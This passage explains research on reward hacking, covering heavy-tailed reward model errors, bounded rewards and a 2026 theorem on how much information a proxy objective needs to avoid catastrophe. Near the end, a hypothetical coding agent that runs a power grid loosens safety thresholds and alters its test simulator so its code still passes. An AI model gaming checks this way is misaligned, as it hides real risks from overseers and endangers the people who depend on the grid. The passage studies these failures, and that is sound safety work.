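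They also searched directly for token sequences with extreme rewards. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would raise average reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.35. In the theorem, by contrast, a policy gains a large reward with little KL divergence. The search could not rule out larger errors because there are more than 10^2,000 possible sequences. Both models are also small by current standards.

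Even with heavy-tailed errors, training might not find the exploit. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence are more likely to increase together, which could also let the true value rise. They worry more about systems that hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. Such a system can still increase its reward by making its rare errors more extreme, and it may give up ordinary quality to do so.

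A bounded reward prevents the exploit, but it can hide real losses. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose developer caps its rewards and penalties. The agent then has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one, and a tail penalty based on the capped reward would not distinguish them either.

Light tails alone do not guarantee good results. Suppose true quality is normally distributed, and the error in the measured reward is zero except when quality is between −1 and 1, where the error is normal with a larger spread than quality. Very high measured rewards then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors, and selecting for them never raises average quality above 1. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a similar link between error and quality explains why too much optimisation made responses worse in earlier experiments, even though reward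 models appear to have light tails.

### When the objective itself is faulty

A faulty objective can be dangerous even if every reward lies between −1 and 1. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies agents that maximise a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for what the designer wants. The proxy is consequentialist, meaning it scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them.

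Under one definition, a result is catastrophic if its expected true reward falls below a threshold T, which lies between what an uninformed policy and a capable agent with a random goal would achieve. An uninformed policy uses no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A robot that follows one will probably just fall over, which is useless but harmless. A capable agent with a random goal uses information about the environment to pursue an objective unrelated to the designer's wishes, and it may rearrange the world in ways that destroy much of what people value.

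Their main theorem assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about the environment, and that the agent then finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The true rewards of different outcomes must be independent of each other, with the same distribution, and unrelated to which outcomes the agent can bring about. To avoid catastrophe, the proxy must then contain at least

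(1/p) × [T × log(T/R) + (1 − T) × log((1 − T) / (1 − R))]

bits of information about the true reward, with logarithms to base 2. R is the average true reward that a capable agent achieves with the best uninformed goal, plus half the standard deviation of that reward. For each outcome, consider the average chance that a capable agent could bring it about. The largest of these chances is p.

The factor 1/p appears because the designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be possible. One good outcome is not enough if the agent probably can't reach it, so the proxy has to identify good outcomes for many different circumstances. In the paper's simplest example, every outcome is either safe, with a true reward of 1, or unsafe, with a true reward of 0. The outcomes fall into 1/p groups, and only one group's outcomes will be attainable. The proxy avoids catastrophe only if, on average, the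 outcome it scores highest within a group is safe in at least a fraction T of the groups.

If T is 0.5 and R is 0.001, the expression in brackets is about 4 bits. If no outcome is attainable more than one time in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or about half a gigabyte. That is a lot of information about someone's wishes, but smaller than many training datasets. Marklund and colleagues reach far larger totals by supposing that one outcome may take terabytes to specify and that the plan needs millions or billions of outcomes. But the bracketed expression measures the information needed to find some safe outcome, which may be much less than a complete description of one.

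The independence assumption is also doubtful, since similar outcomes usually have similar value. A second theorem allows for this by grouping outcomes with the same reward into cells, and p becomes the chance of reaching a cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that p may still be tiny, but their argument requires all the outcomes in a cell to be attainable in exactly the same circumstances. If a broad cell such as "the power grid keeps running as it does today" is almost always attainable, p is close to 1 and the bound is only a few bits. The theorem therefore describes conditions under which catastrophe follows, but does not show that present or future AI systems meet them.

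The same paper gives a reason for limiting an agent's abilities. For any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy containing that much information and a KL penalty strength with which a limited agent does better than any uninformed policy, provided that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. The KL penalty is useful here because the theorem assumes finitely many outcomes, so rewards cannot be heavy-tailed. But the theorem does not specify how strong the penalty should be.

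In the paper's simplest example, a tail penalty does not help if it uses the same faulty proxy. Each policy leads to a single certain outcome, so the expected shortfall is the negative of the proxy reward, and J is 1 + λ times the proxy reward. Every risk weight therefore ranks the policies the same way, and the agent chooses the same catastrophic outcome as it would without the penalty.

When outcomes are uncertain, a tail penalty can change the agent's choice, but not necessarily for the better. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that manages a power grid and earns rewards for avoiding outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. This raises the actual risk of a huge blackout. If the outcomes with the lowest proxy reward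 are days with many shutdowns, a tail penalty on that reward strengthens the incentive to loosen the thresholds.

The penalty cannot add information about the designer's wishes that is missing from the proxy. One possible improvement is to apply it across several reward functions that fit the available evidence, so that an outcome scores badly if even a few of them give it a very low reward. This would protect against a harm only if at least one of the functions accounts for it.

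Marklund and colleagues instead suggest that the designer keep correcting the proxy while the agent works, and that the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Their theorem about information assumes a fixed proxy, so it does not cover this arrangement. In the power-grid example, an engineer could restore the safety thresholds if she noticed the change before a blackout. For a harm as final as extinction, the designer would have to correct the proxy before the harm first occurred.
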